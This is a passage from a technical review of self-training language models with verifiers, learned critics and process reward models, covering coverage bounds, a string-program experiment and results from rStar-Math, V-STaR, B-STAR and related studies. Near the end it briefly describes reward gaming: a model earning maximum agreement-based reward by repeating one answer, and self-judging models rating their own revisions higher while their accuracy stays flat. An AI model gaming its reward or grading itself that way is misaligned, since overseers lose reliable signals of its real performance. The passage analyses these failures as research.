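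The fine-tuning version samples N responses per prompt, keeps the one to which the base model gives the highest probability, and trains on it. It is best-of-N with the model's own log-probability as the score. The cost depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / q(y*),

where y* is the most probable response to the prompt. If y* has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. If the probability is 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the rest, C is 501, even though the average probability is much higher. A few badly covered prompts can dominate the cost.

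Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and observes their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. The fine-tuning version needs on the order of C/ε² samples to succeed on all but a fraction ε of prompts, ignoring factors for the complexity of the model class and the required confidence. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors if the target probability for the top response is fixed. The proof assumes that the model being trained can represent the best-of-N distribution. Choosing the number of samples separately for each prompt improves the dependence on ε to 1/ε, which is a theoretical reason to allow hard tasks more attempts.

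Online exploration can avoid the dependence on C. The developer collects new responses from the model during training and adds a bonus for exploring unfamiliar ones. The number of samples needed then depends on how well feedback about some responses predicts the scores of others. In a simplified class of models with d features, exploration needs a number of samples polynomial in d, while fine-tuning can need exponentially many. The guarantee assumes that the top response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin, that log-probabilities are bounded, and that the model class contains the solution. The algorithm must also be able to look up the probability of any response, including ones it has not sampled.

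All these results concern the base model's most probable response, which may be wrong. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, fine-tuning Phi3.5-Mini on the most probable of 50 responses raised its accuracy by a relative 19% on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures are favorable because the researchers picked combinations of model and task that had looked promising beforehand and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

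### Scores for single steps

Coverage is hard to achieve when outputs are long. If half the options are acceptable at each of 20 steps, a random solution is right at every step about once in a million attempts. A process reward model, which scores partial solutions, could avoid most of that search. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, show that the ideal score is the probability that the generator, continuing from the partial solution, will end with an output that passes. If the sampler weights each possible next step by this score, it reproduces the conditioned distribution exactly. In the 20-step example, this reduces the work from about a million attempts to on the order of 40 step-level samples.

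Small errors in the critic's scores can undo the guarantee. In one example, the generator writes a string of the letters a, b and c, and a string passes if it contains no c. The critic's scores are correct except that it overrates every valid partial string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 10%, the sampler chooses a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,600 letters, that produces about 838 a's instead of the expected 800, a difference of nearly two standard deviations. The distance from the correct distribution grows as ε√H for strings of length H, until the two distributions hardly overlap.

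Every string in that example still passes, so the harm is to the mix of outputs. A different error removes the critic's benefit entirely: its score arrives one step late, reflecting the previous choice instead of the current one. The sampler then gets no guidance about what to do next and reproduces the base model's distribution. In the paper's example, an ideal critic would raise the share of good steps from 50% to 73%, while the late one leaves it at 50%.

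Rohatgi and colleagues' remedy is to let the sampler backtrack. At each point it can add a step or erase one, with probabilities that depend on the generator and the critic, so a later score can lead it to undo a bad choice. If the scores for complete outputs are exact, the sampler eventually produces complete outputs in the right proportions, despite errors in the scores for partial ones.

In self-training, the verifier still checks every finished output, so a poor step-level critic cannot add a failing one to the training set. But the critic can waste attempts or skew which passing outputs are generated.

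### Routes beyond the base model

The limits on filtering and ranking apply to one task at a time and assume a perfect fit and a fixed sampling method. A real training loop can exceed them in several ways, some better supported by theory than others.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) studies a loop in which an imperfect verifier has information the generator lacks. The generator is a linear regression model fitted to a limited set of real data. It produces synthetic data points, the verifier accepts those consistent with its approximate estimate of the true coefficients, and the model is refitted to the accepted points. One round reduces the error if filtering removes more error from noise than the verifier's bias adds. Over many rounds, the model's coefficients converge to the center of the verifier's estimate, whether or not that center is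 correct. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

Repetition matters here, unlike in the conditioning argument, because a regression model cannot perfectly fit a distribution whose tails have been removed. After each refit, it again scatters points around its new line, and the verifier again removes those farthest from the verifier's line. The theorem assumes that the linear model has the right form, that the verifier's range of plausible coefficients includes the true ones, and that the number of accepted points keeps growing. If the result carries over to language models, a verifier's systematic false positives will not average out over repeated rounds.

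**Generalization from solved tasks.** Training on one task can improve another if they share skills. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, model a generator that already has a fixed set of skills and has to learn which one to use at each step. It trains only on outputs that pass. For each skill and step they define the task-advantage ratio,

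P(pass | the generator uses this skill here) / P(pass | it uses another).

Training makes the skill more likely when the ratio is above 1 and less likely when it is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step throughout training, the pass rate approaches 100% after a number of updates that grows with the square of the solution's length. Under this theory, training can produce new combinations of skills, but not new skills. The advantage can also be too small to use. For example, when the task is to learn which of d bits determine an answer of "odd" or "even", a generator that starts with uniform choices has an advantage of only 1/2^(d−1), so the learning time grows exponentially with d.

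A weak base model can learn the wrong skill from correct outputs. In one example, two tasks, A and B, are equally common, and a solution consists of two choices, each either 1 or 2. Choosing 1 twice solves both tasks, while choosing 2 twice solves only A. If the generator initially picks 1 less than a third of the time, training leads it to choose 2 every time, and its pass rate stays at 50%.

Whether the trap occurs depends on how the training set weights the tasks. Suppose the generator picks choice 1 20% of the time, and solves task A in 68% of attempts but task B in only 4%. The keep-all set then consists mostly of solutions to A, and choice 1 makes up just 11% of it, so training on that set makes choice 1 even rarer. If the generator instead made eight attempts per task, and one correct solution were kept for each solved task without ranking, choice 1 would make up 26% of the set. Training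 would then move the generator in the right direction, toward choice 1. A critic that judges only correctness could not distinguish between the correct solutions to a task.

A loop can also explore by changing what it samples, for example by showing the model the correct answer, as Zelikman and colleagues did, or by using step-level guidance. The exploration theorem of Huang and colleagues shows that such changes can remove the coverage condition in principle, but it uses a score that differs between any two responses of different probability. A pass-or-fail check scores every failure zero, so until the first success there is no signal about where to explore. The theorem therefore does not show that exploration would work with such a check.

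**A critic with different training data.** Song and colleagues tested judges of various sizes on the outputs of other models in the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. For a given generator, the gap was larger when the judge was more capable. For a given judge, it shrank as the generator became more capable, presumably because the remaining errors were harder to spot.

An image experiment by Yi and colleagues is closer to the case of a trained critic. Their generator started from only 500 images of handwritten digits. A critic trained on both synthetic images and 60,000 real ones scored the generator's outputs, and the top 10% for each digit became the next training set. After 40 rounds, the generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 real images. With critics trained on less real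 data, progress stopped early or reversed.

The gain in that experiment plausibly came from the 59,500 images that the critic was trained on and the generator was not. The regression theorem covers a verifier that accepts or rejects outputs, not a critic that ranks the outputs that passed a weaker check, so it does not show how much a generator would gain from a critic trained on fuller test results.

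## A controlled test with an exact verifier

Strozzi's string-program experiment measured how much a critic trained on fuller test results can add to a weaker check. The interpreter is exact and every task has held-out examples, so Strozzi could tell which of the outputs that passed the weaker check were right on each task. This showed where the critic's gain occurred.

### The language, the interpreter and the two models

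The language imitates FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column after the user types an example or two. *Quantitative Programming by Examples* (2019) gives a simplified FlashFill grammar, in which a program builds its output from constant strings and from substrings of the input, each defined by a start and an end position. Strozzi's programs join up to three such pieces in the easier of two task banks and up to four in the harder one. A position can be an offset from either end of the input or depend on a matched pattern, and some programs also change letter case.

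Strozzi calls the language a "trapdoor" because running a known program on some inputs is easy, but working back from inputs and outputs to the program is hard. Tasks are therefore easy to produce by running a program on several inputs, showing the solver some of the resulting input-output pairs and holding back the rest. Checking a candidate program takes negligible compute and is exact, so a wrong program can pass only if the visible examples are too few to rule it out. There are no flaky tests or misread answers, which complicate most studies of code and mathematics.

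The generator and the critic both run on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card. Each has its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of the frozen base. The critic's score is the margin between its "yes" and its "no" when asked whether a survivor will also work on unseen inputs:

s = logit("yes") − logit("no"),

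where a logit is the model's raw score for a word before conversion to a probability. If these were the only two possible answers, the probability of "yes" would be 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a margin of 0 means 50% and a margin of 2 means 88%. The critic writes out no reasoning first. It also reads only the text of the program and never sees what the program returns on a new input.

### Two programs that fit the same examples

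Take an invented task with two visible examples, in which "report-07.pdf" becomes "07" and "budget-12.pdf" becomes "12". Two of the generator's programs fit both.

| Program | report-07.pdf | budget-12.pdf | agenda-104.pdf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text between the hyphen and the period | 07 | 12 | 104 |
| Fifth and sixth characters from the end | 07 | 12 | 04 |

The interpreter accepts both programs because it runs them only on the first two file names. If the held-out examples include "agenda-104.pdf" with the output "104", the second program is a false positive.

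An extra visible example helps only if the programs disagree on it. "survey-35.pdf" would leave both in play.

### Why the critic has most to do at two examples

Strozzi tried 1, 2, 3 and 5 visible examples and measured how often survivors of the same task disagreed on the held-out inputs. They disagreed most often with two visible examples.

Mixed tasks, which have both right and wrong survivors, are not most common with one example, even though the check is weakest there. If the only example is "report-07.pdf", a program that always prints "07" passes, as does any other program that happens to produce those two characters. But a single example also makes it hard for the generator to find the intended rule, so many tasks have only wrong survivors. A second example removes some wrong programs and makes right ones easier to find.

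A rough model shows how these two effects can produce a peak. Let r be the chance that one sample is right, and w the chance that it is wrong but fits the visible examples. If the eight samples are independent, the chance of a mixed task is

1 − (1 − r)^8 − (1 − w)^8 + (1 − r − w)^8.

The values of r and w below are invented, to show the shape of the curve.

| Visible examples | Right (r) | Wrong but fitting (w) | Mixed tasks |
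|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% | 57% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 72% |
| 3 | 30% | 7% | 41% |
| 5 | 35% | 2% | 14% |

If r stayed the same, the mixed share could only fall as examples were added, so the rise from one to two comes entirely from the generator doing better.

With five examples, the interpreter rejects nearly all the wrong programs, which leaves the critic little to rank. A better generator can have the same effect. Strozzi also saw disagreement shrink as self-training improved the generator. The two-example setting used in the main test is therefore the most favorable to a critic, and a developer with a more complete check should expect a smaller gain.

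### What the critic gained

Across six evaluation splits, the critic's top choice solved 9.1 percentage points more tasks than an unranked pick, and it solved more on every split. On mixed tasks, the critic's top choice was correct 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for the unranked pick.

The counts from one split, with random seed 1234, show the whole calculation.

| Group | Tasks | Right, unranked pick | Right, critic |
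|---|---|---|---|
| Right under any pick | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| Mixed | 45 | 24 | 42 |
| No right survivor | 112 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 67 | 85 |

The verifier ceiling, the most tasks any selector could solve, is 43 + 45, or 88. The unranked pick left 21 of those unsolved. The critic solved a net 18 more tasks, about 86% of the possible gain, so a perfect critic would have solved only three more. No selector could have solved the remaining tasks, which make up more than half the bank.

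The critic's lead is unlikely to be due to luck in which tasks were drawn. In the worst case for the critic, its three misses were all on tasks the unranked pick solved. The two would then differ on 24 tasks, with the critic right on 21, and fair coin flips would produce a result at least that lopsided less than once in 3,000 tries. However, the six splits all used the same trained adapters, so they do not show how much the result would vary if Strozzi trained the critic again from a different seed.

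The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. Strozzi's abstract calls the baseline "verifier-filtered best-of-k", which here means picking one of the programs that passed the verifier without ranking them. Picking the first one sampled gives the same expected score as picking one at random, because the samples are independent and their order is unrelated to their quality. Removing duplicates before a random pick would change the expected score, since a program the generator wrote five times would then count only once.

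A rule that preferred, say, the shortest surviving program would be a different baseline, perhaps one harder to beat, and would take almost no extra compute. Strozzi lists best-of-n or self-consistency, STaR and the base model's own pass@k as baselines, but no hand-written preference for simple programs. Such a rule might have solved some of the 18 tasks without any training.

### From choosing answers to choosing training data

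Strozzi's critic picked answers at evaluation but never picked training examples. The held-out check in the self-training rounds had already removed the errors the critic was good at spotting, so adding the critic would have made little difference to how correct the data was.

The evaluation results allow a guess at what would have happened without the held-out check. With the six-split group shares (23% all right, 24% mixed, 13% all wrong), keeping one unranked survivor per task would give a training set that is about 40% wrong. Using the critic's choices would reduce that to about 25%, which is better but still poor for training. Nearly all the remaining wrong examples would come from the all-wrong tasks. More sampling would not have fixed most of those tasks, since the share with only wrong survivors was still about 11% at 64 samples per task.

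This does not show how much the generator would improve. That depends on how wrong programs that fit their prompts affect fine-tuning, and on how much a keep-all set gains from being larger.

Another limit is that the critic shares a base model with the generator, and Strozzi notes that a critic built on a separate base would be a cleaner test. Sharing a base could make the measured gain too small if the critic has the same blind spots as the generator, or too large if it recognizes the generator's typical mistakes more easily. The test also covers only one model, one language and one way of generating tasks, with no result on a standard benchmark for synthesizing programs from examples.

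The way of generating tasks may matter most. For a program with no randomness, Bayes' rule gives

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P(examples | program),

and the last factor is 1 for every program that fits and 0 for every other. The visible examples therefore cannot order the survivors at all. Whatever orders them is a prior, meaning a belief about which programs are likely to be intended, and a critic is a way of learning one. Strozzi's synthetic tasks all follow one distribution over programs, so a critic trained on such tasks can learn the habits of the task generator. On requests from real users, whose habits are more varied, the same critic might do much worse.

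### Ranking programs before language models

Researchers in programming by example met this problem years earlier, on real spreadsheets. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) is about picking a correct program from the huge set that fits a user's few examples. In one case, an Excel user wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gave one example, "Roger" becoming "Mr. Roger". More than ten million FlashFill programs fit that example, but many of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from "Roger" and go wrong on the next name. In another case, the user wanted to extract the city from "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". Taking the third alphabetic word works for that address but returns "Los" when the city is Los Angeles. Taking the text between the first two commas works for both.

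Simplicity alone does not settle these cases. The first requires treating a single letter as a constant, but that would be a mistake for a third user, who wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser".

Singh and Gulwani labelled their training data much as Strozzi later did. A program counts as correct if it fits all of a task's examples, and as incorrect if it fits one but fails another. Their loss function compares the highest-scored correct program with the highest-scored incorrect one, which is the same comparison that determines whether a critic's top choice is correct. It ignores the order of the rest because the user needs only one program that works.

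The learned ranking did much better than a hand-written rule favoring small, simple programs on tasks from the Excel product team and help forums. In one run with 123 test tasks, the learned ranking found the right transformation from a single example on 91, while the rule found none. Across ten runs, the learned ranking needed an average of 1.49 examples, compared with 4.17 for the rule. So a learned prior can help a great deal on real requests too, at least when they are as repetitive as spreadsheet editing. The result also partly addresses the worry about Strozzi's baseline, since preferring simple programs worked poorly in the original FlashFill language.

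*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (2017) is closer to a test of selection alone. For each of 447 string-transformation tasks, the researchers added examples until a correct program appeared among the 1,000 simplest that fit them, so a perfect ranking would have solved every task. Picking at random from these programs solved 13.7% of tasks, the existing hand-tuned ranking solved 76.4%, and the learned ranking solved 83.5% of tasks kept out of its training. The hand-tuned figure is inflated because Microsoft's engineers had tuned that ranking on these same tasks.

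The random pick did far worse there than Strozzi's 53.3% on mixed tasks. The tasks differ, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but much of the difference arises because a random pick from an enumerated list is as likely to land on a strange program as a natural one, whereas a trained generator writes natural programs more often. Sampling from a language model therefore already does part of the ranking, so a critic has less to add.

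The 2017 study also used evidence that Strozzi's critic lacks, namely each candidate program's outputs on unlabeled rows. A spreadsheet user usually labels one or two rows but has many more, so the system can run every candidate on the rest. In one example, the user wants a closing bracket after codes such as "[CPT-00350". A program that always appends a bracket turns "[CPT-115]" into "[CPT-115]]", which stands out from the other outputs. On held-out tasks, a ranking based only on outputs was right 66.5% of the time, against 57.9% for one based only on the program's structure. The full system combined output and structure features with features of the program's execution. It also summed the scores of different programs that gave the same outputs, which makes sense when the user cares about the result and not the code.

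Anyone training on verified programs can use the same method if the tasks come with extra inputs, which don't need answers. In the file-name task, comparing "104" with "04" would be easier for a critic than comparing two programs.

### Learned selection in mathematics and code

This test does not show whether a small critic can close most of the gap outside a toy language. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) trained selectors with 1.7 billion parameters for mathematics and programming. Their selector reads all the candidates in one prompt, compares them in writing and outputs the number of the one it selects, whereas Strozzi's critic scores each program alone. Comparison can reveal the step where two solutions diverge, but it yields only a winner, with no score to which a developer could apply the same threshold across tasks.

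Each training set contained 2 to 16 candidates from Qwen3-1.7B, of which at least one and at most half were correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded the selector for choosing a correct candidate. Sets with only correct or only incorrect candidates would have provided no training signal, since every choice would earn the same reward.

In the results below, the same 1.7-billion-parameter generator produced eight candidates per problem. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, and LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems. Each benchmark uses the selector trained for its subject. The last column divides the trained selector's gain over a single sample by the largest gain possible.

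| Benchmark | Single sample | Majority vote | Untrained selector | Trained selector | Ceiling (pass@8) | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 45.4% | 63.3% | 48.8% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 80% |
| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 52.6% | 38.3% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 74% |
| HMMT 2025 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.3% | 53.3% | 40% |
| LiveCodeBench | 33.5% | n/a | 34.7% | 36.8% | 45.6% | 28% |

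On the two AIME sets, the share of the gap closed is near Strozzi's 86%, but a majority vote, which needs no critic, closes almost as much. The learned selector is more useful on HMMT, where it added 11 points and voting added none. These competition sets are small, and scores vary by several points between runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Training the critic clearly mattered. Given the same prompt, the untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model chose candidates that were barely better than a single sample. A test that only prompted a small generator to judge its own candidates would have made a learned critic look useless.

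The selector also worked with stronger generators. The one trained on mathematics had seen only the smaller model's work, yet with candidates from Qwen3-8B it raised accuracy on HMMT from 40.4% to 56.3%, just under the ceiling of 56.7%. A critic can therefore be useful to a generator more capable than itself. All these models belong to one family, so Strozzi's question about a critic with a separate base model remains unanswered.

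The results for code are less encouraging. The trained selector gained 3.4 points out of a possible 12, and an untrained 8-billion-parameter selector did better, at 41.2%. Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons. First, their labels came from unit tests, which pass some buggy programs and fail some sound ones, so the selector learned partly from wrong labels. Second, judging code takes a wider range of knowledge, from edge cases to running time. Strozzi's critic had exact labels and judged programs only a few operations long, which probably explains much of its 92.5%. The comparison is flawed, though, because Toshniwal and colleagues' candidates had not passed any check first, so their selector had to reject obvious failures as well as subtle ones.

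*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates the ways selection can fail on code after a check has run. The researchers drew up to 500 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and selected among them with CodeT, which relies on model-written tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, CodeT solved 54.7%. The best possible use of the same test results would have solved 61.7%, and about 80% of tasks had a correct program somewhere in the pool. The 18.6-point gap between those last two figures corresponds to Strozzi's mixed tasks. Right and wrong programs behave alike on every available test, so no rule based on those tests can tell them apart, though a critic that reads the code might. On LiveCodeBench the corresponding gap was only 8.9 points, and 57% of tasks had no correct program even after 500 attempts.

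A model can also search for an input that separates two programs. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) trains one to do this. Given a problem and two candidate solutions, the model runs them, studies the results and writes a small program that generates a valid input on which they differ. In the file-name task, it would search for something like "agenda-104.pdf". Finding that input does not show whether "104" or "04" is right. If a majority vote among the candidates decides, it will pick the wrong output whenever most of them share the same mistake.

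## Learned critics inside self-training on mathematics and code

A critic that picks better answers may still do little to improve a training set. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises a test score directly, but in a training set it matters only to the extent that it changes what the generator writes on other problems. To measure that effect, researchers have to train one copy of the generator on the critic's choices and another on verified outputs chosen without the critic, then compare the two models.

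Several studies have made some version of this comparison, mostly on mathematics, using an answer check as the verifier. Nearly all solutions that pass this check reach the reference answer, so a critic can help only by removing those with faulty reasoning or by favoring those more useful for training.

### Two solutions per problem, with and without a critic

In *rStar-Math*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closest to isolating the critic's effect. They used a seven-billion-parameter generator from three earlier rounds of self-training to build three training sets from 747,000 problems with known answers. Each set had two correct solutions per problem, and they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on each with the same recipe.

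- For the first set, they sampled solutions and took two correct ones without ranking them.
- For the second, they sampled 32 solutions per problem and took the two correct ones that a critic ranked highest. They call this set "rejection sampling".
- For the third, they took two correct solutions from a tree search that gives every step a value.

| Benchmark | Before training | Unranked pick | Critic's top two | Step values from search |
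|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 58.8% | 72.4% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 22.5% | 45.0% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 21.8% | 41.0% | 44.7% | 47.1% |
| College Math | 41.6% | 48.0% | 50.8% | 52.5% |
| GSM8K | 91.6% | 87.5% | 89.3% | 89.7% |
| Gaokao 2023 | 51.7% | 57.1% | 61.7% | 65.7% |

Training on the critic's set beat training on the unranked pick on all seven benchmarks, by an average of 2.8 points. Training on the unranked pick itself raised scores by an average of 10.4 points over the starting model, so most of the improvement needed no critic. The seven results come from one training run per set, so they are weaker evidence than seven independent tests. On AIME and AMC, the critic's lead is only one problem each.

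Guan and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of solutions to the same problem. They chose the preferred solutions from those with the highest average step values in their tree search, and the rejected ones from those with the lowest. A step's value records how often it led to the right answer, so the critic learned from some evidence about the reasoning as well as from the answer check.

The 32-sample figure applies to the ranked set, and the unranked set may have come from fewer samples. If so, it would include fewer hard problems, which could account for part of the 2.8 points.

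### What the tree search changes

The third set comes from Monte Carlo tree search, which builds solutions one step at a time and returns to promising partial solutions to try other continuations. Each step pairs a line of reasoning with Python code, and the search drops any step whose code fails to run. When a solution reaches the right answer, every step on its path gains a point. A wrong answer costs each step a point. A step's value Q is its total divided by its number of visits N, so a step that led to eight right answers and two wrong ones has a value of (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. At each branch the search follows the step with the highest

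Q + 2√(ln N_parent / N),

where N_parent counts visits to the preceding step. The second term favors steps that the search has rarely tried. From the third round on, a process reward model gives each new step a starting value, so the search doesn't have to begin blind.

The resulting set beat the critic's top two by a further 3.8 points on average, and four more problems solved on AIME account for half of that lead. The two sets differ in their candidate solutions as well as in how those were ranked. The search discards steps whose code fails to run before a solution is complete, which is a stricter rule that needs no critic. When 16 searches failed to solve a problem, Guan and colleagues also made extra attempts, first 64 and then, if necessary, 128. The share of Olympiad-level problems with a correct solution rose from 62% in the third round to 81% in the fourth. The third set therefore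 probably contains hard problems that the other two lack, and the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the step values.

The loop was not pure self-training either, because a 236-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, wrote the solutions for the first round.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, had combined tree search with self-training a few months earlier. They trained a model to predict a value v for each partial solution, which starts at zero and follows

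v_k = max(v_{k−1} + w_k, 0), where w_k = (1 − v_{k−1}) / (m_k + 1) × (1 − 2r_k).

Here r_k is 0 if step k is right and 1 if it is wrong, and m_k is the number of steps still needed. Over three correct steps, the value rises from 1/3 to 2/3 to 1. If the second step is wrong, two steps are still needed, and the value drops from 1/3 to 1/9. The search uses these values to decide which partial solutions to extend. An answer check then selects the correct solutions for training.

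Zhang and colleagues compared their search-based method with ordinary sampling plus an answer check. After two rounds, the search-trained models led by 2.2 to 2.6 points on average across three benchmarks, for each of three starting models. On MATH, the benchmark closest to the training problems, the differences were +0.8, +0.5 and −2.0 points. The rest of the lead came from hard Chinese exam questions and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 four-option, graduate-level science questions. For two of the models, the GPQA lead was five questions, with scores close to the 25% expected from guessing.

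One starting model, a version of Mistral-7B already tuned for mathematics, got worse on MATH under every method. Its score fell from 29.3% to 24.4% with the search and to 23.9% with the answer check. Each method also generated its own training data, so the sets could differ in size, problems covered and solutions. These results are therefore weak evidence for the value model as a selector.

### A critic with the same labels as the verifier

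*V-STaR* tested a critic inside the training loop on MBPP and found no substantial gain. Its usual method samples 16 programs per task in each of three rounds and trains the generator on every correct one. It also trains a critic on both the correct and incorrect programs with direct preference optimization, but uses that critic only after training, to choose among answers to test problems.

In the variant, the critic also filtered the training data. The researchers sampled 64 programs per task, set aside those that failed the tests, and kept the eight correct programs that the critic scored highest. After three rounds, the generator solved 46.3% of test tasks with one attempt, and 53.2% when the critic chose among 64. The researchers concluded that the simpler method, which leaves the critic out of the training loop, was preferable for this task. The variant used four times as many samples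 per round, which makes the lack of a clear gain stronger evidence against it, but it kept at most eight correct programs per task, while the usual method could keep up to 16.

The critic may have added so little because it learned from the same test results that the verifier used to filter the programs. Every survivor was therefore labeled "correct", and no training pair taught the critic to prefer one survivor to another. It could only give lower scores to survivors that resembled failures. Strozzi's critic, by contrast, had labels from held-out examples that some of the survivors failed. Uesato and colleagues' GSM8K result suggests that a critic can sometimes detect errors its labels miss in mathematics, but short programs with about three tests each may offer fewer clues.

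The same kind of critic was useful at test time, where the candidates had not passed any check. The full method beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in code. To measure such selection reliably, the researchers derived a counterpart to the pass@k formula. Rank N candidates by score, and let a_i be 1 if the candidate at rank i is correct and 0 if not. Then

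best-of-k = Σ a_i × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k).

The critic picks the candidate at rank i from a random group of k only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it. Suppose five of ten candidates are correct, at ranks 1, 3, 4, 6 and 8. The critic picks a correct candidate in 143 of the 210 possible groups of four, including 84 in which it picks the top-ranked one. Its best-of-4 score is thus 68%, compared with 50% for a random pick and 98% for a perfect selector.

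### A threshold that rejects almost nothing

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, added a process reward model to an answer check by summing their scores. A solution's reward is

r = [1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0] + p,

where p is the lowest score the critic gives to any step, on a scale from −1 to 1. Solutions with r above a threshold qualify for training.

With the default threshold of 0, this rule accepts nearly every correct solution, excluding only those with a p of exactly −1. It also accepts a wrong solution whenever p is positive. Zeng and colleagues' full method, B-STAR, adjusts the threshold automatically and used −0.1 for eight of its nine rounds. At that setting, if the formula is taken literally, the critic rejects no correct solutions and accepts a larger share of the wrong ones.

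The critic could still affect which of the qualifying solutions enter training. Each round produces 64 solutions for each of 11,500 problems, or 736,000 in total, and only 67,500 enter training. Zeng and colleagues do not specify how they choose these from the solutions that qualify. If they favored high scores, the critic would have far more influence than it has through the threshold alone.

They compared the answer check alone with the combined reward in three versions of the loop. ReST-EM restarts training from the original model each round, iterative fine-tuning continues from the latest weights, and the online version also carries over the optimizer state.

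| Version of the loop | GSM8K, answer check | GSM8K, with critic | MATH, answer check | MATH, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 40.5% | 46.3% | 22.8% | 24.2% |
| Iterative | 42.8% | 46.6% | 24.2% | 24.4% |
| Online | 44.0% | 46.8% | 23.0% | 23.2% |

All the training problems came from MATH, but the critic helped more on GSM8K. The MATH test set has 500 problems, so a difference of 0.2 points is one problem. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the MATH problems were too hard for a seven-billion-parameter critic to judge well. That would explain the small gain on MATH, but not what the critic improved in the training data that carried over to easier problems.

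B-STAR reached 53.8% on GSM8K and 27.8% on MATH. Every round, it adjusts the threshold and the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the samples are. Adjusting only the temperature gave 53.1% on GSM8K and 25.0% on MATH, while adjusting only the threshold gave 49.1% and 24.6%. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the loop had no critic, and adjusting the temperature raised the score from 17.3% to 19.6%. Much of B-STAR's advantage therefore comes from adjusting how it samples candidates.

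The method picks its settings by maximizing a balance score, averaged over a few hundred problems:

min(u / u*, 1) × u / n.

Here n is the number of selected solutions to a problem, u is the number of distinct correct ones among them, and u* is a target for u, set to six in these experiments. A problem with twelve selected solutions, nine of them distinct and correct, scores 0.75, and one with three, all distinct and correct, scores 0.50. The cap at 1 keeps easy problems with dozens of correct solutions from dominating the score, the same imbalance that the keep-all rule creates.

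### When the model judges its own work

All the methods so far used reference answers or tests, but *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) used neither. Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each of about 53,000 mathematics questions, and the same model then judged every solution in three stages. It first guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question. Next it looked for factual and logical errors, and finally it judged whether the solution was complete and correct. Each stage ran five times, and a solution was discarded if any run rejected it.

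Training on solutions that passed the filter raised accuracy by an average of 8.4 points across AIME 2026 and HMMT, compared with 2.4 points for training on unfiltered solutions. In code, filtered training raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average, while unfiltered training lowered it by 1.6. Using a single prompt to judge whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, raised accuracy in mathematics by 4.9 points, so the form of the judgment seems to matter as well as the number of votes.

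Other results from the same experiments suggest a smaller benefit. On four other mathematics benchmarks, which Lee and Liang used to choose when to stop training, unfiltered solutions gave an average gain of 3.8 points and filtered ones 5.0. In code, generating one program per question and judging each stage three times gave an average gain of 4.1 points, almost the same as the full procedure, which generates eight programs and judges each stage five times. With one program per question there is nothing to rank, so the whole gain came from leaving some questions out.

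Zhang and colleagues also tested self-judgment. Models trained on solutions they had scored themselves averaged 0.3 to 1.1 points higher across the three benchmarks than models trained with the answer check. Many of those scores were close to guessing, so this is better read as a tie.

Self-judgment can fail badly when a model keeps revising its work until it approves the result. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B attempt hard mathematics problems, criticize its own solutions and revise them for up to 20 rounds. The scores it gave itself kept rising while its accuracy stayed almost flat. Lee and Liang's model judged independent samples, which were not revised after judging. Repeated revision is more like choosing from a very large pool, which favors solutions that the judge mistakenly rates highly.

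Another way to verify samples without reference answers is to take a majority vote and accept those that give the most common answer. Suppose 30% of samples on a problem give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one. The vote accepts the wrong answer and rejects the right one. Training on the accepted samples makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin. Ranking the accepted samples cannot help, because all of them are wrong. If the reward is based on agreement, a model can eventually get the maximum reward by giving the same answer every time.

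### One accepted solution against all of them

Lee and Liang also compared two ways of using the accepted solutions. Keeping only the first accepted solution to each question gave the 8.4-point gain, while keeping all of them gave a 4.9-point gain. On the four benchmarks used during training, the gains were 5.0 and 2.7 points, respectively. Keeping only the first solution did better with less data, and no critic ranked the accepted solutions in either case.

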